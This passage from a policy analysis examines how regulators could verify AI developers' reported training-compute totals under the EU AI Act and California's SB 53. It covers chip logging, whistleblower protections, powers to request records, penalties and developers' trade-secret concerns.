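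The chips could in principle keep the log themselves. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal for chips that record their own activity, with regular inspections and tracking of chips through the supply chain, but say the technology isn't available yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. With in-house chips, the company under inspection would also have designed the device that recorded its activity, so outside engineers would have to examine the design as well as the log.

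### Employees who know

Falsifying the compute count for a large training run would involve several people. Some engineers know how many chips the run used, others know the size of the model or the dataset, and the finance staff know what the run cost. A developer that reported only half of its chips and half of its tokens would need all of them to stay quiet.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest extending protection to employees of both model providers and cloud companies, and giving them secure ways to report anonymously. European protection may not do much to help an engineer in a US data center, since a dispute about dismissal would normally go to an American court.

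SB 53's own whistleblower rules protect only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training jobs might not qualify. California's general labor law should fill most of this gap, because it protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state or federal law to the government.

Whistleblowers are more likely to reveal deliberate fraud than a wrong total. An engineer told to delete half the log will know something is wrong, but one who works only on pre-training may not know that the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data has taken the model over a threshold.

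### Legal powers in the EU and California

The European Commission has much stronger powers to check a compute figure than California does.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its total to the government | Yes, above 10^25 | No |
| Power to demand compute records | Article 91 | None specific to compute |
| Power to examine the model | Article 92 | None |
| Compulsory outside audit of the compute total | No | No |
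| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. This power is broad enough to cover chip logs, profiler readings and electricity bills. The AI Office began sending formal requests for information in August 2026.

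A provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a careless count could be punished as well as a dishonest one. The maximum fine for a company with $400 billion in yearly turnover would be $12 billion.

If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model with the help of independent experts. The office can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. An expert with the source code and the model's settings could work out the number of active parameters, which would help with the architecture-based count. The expert couldn't reliably determine how many tokens the developer used, because a finished model doesn't contain a reliable record of that. Neither article mentions inspecting a data center.

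The Act's scientific panel of outside experts can also prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Those conditions include exceeding the compute threshold.

These powers apply to the provider, not to its suppliers. The Commission can ask Google for its delivery records and electricity bills, but Article 91 doesn't let it demand the originals from Broadcom or an American electricity company. Most of the hardware is outside Europe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, which leaves at most 10% for Europe. The Commission would need other governments' cooperation to compare a provider's copies with its suppliers' records. Even without that comparison, forging a document would be riskier for a provider that knows another company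 has the original.

SB 53 relies more on what companies choose to publish. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A false compute total doesn't clearly fall under either prohibition, because it is a statement about arithmetic. The violation would more likely be failing to publish the required framework or transparency report. To prove that, the Attorney General would have to establish the real total, and the statute provides no routine audit that could do so. An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement.

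Dean and Larsen suggest a way around part of this problem. If a company wrote compute disclosure into its SB 53 framework, lying about its compute could count as a false statement about following the framework. They would then move the disclosure into financial reports, or under a law with heavier penalties, as soon as possible. But the suggestion works only for companies that already accept that the law covers them. A developer that falsely reports a total below the threshold wouldn't publish a framework.

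*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify their claims. The report says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For compute, the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification. The Department of Technology's yearly review, which must consider outside verification, could begin to change this.

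### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep these records private. Parameter and token counts are valuable to competitors, and the number of chips assigned to a run can reveal how important the run is to the company. Sharing detailed records also creates a security risk, because a regulator that holds them for every leading developer is an attractive target for hackers.

The total reveals less than the inputs used to calculate it. A total of 1.4 × 10^26 operations fits a model with 600 billion active parameters trained on 38.4 trillion tokens, but it also fits one with 300 billion trained on 77 trillion. A competitor who could estimate the number of parameters from the model's price or speed could then work out the number of tokens, though the total would still be much less useful to them than the full design.

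Companies also release similar information when they want to. OpenAI has published its total power capacity for three successive years, and Meta announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Anthropic's filing with US securities regulators describes its spending on compute. These company-wide figures are less sensitive than the details of one model, but they weaken the argument that any disclosure about computing capacity would do serious harm.

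A regulator can check records without publishing them, though the records could still leak. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and to request only strictly necessary data. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the redactions in general terms and keep the originals for five years.

A regulator can reduce that risk by asking first for the hardware records, which are less sensitive. If these put the total far above a threshold, the regulator doesn't need to ask for more. For a model near a threshold, an auditor could read the parameter and token counts on the developer's premises and report only whether the total is above or below the threshold. The public would still learn which models the law covers.
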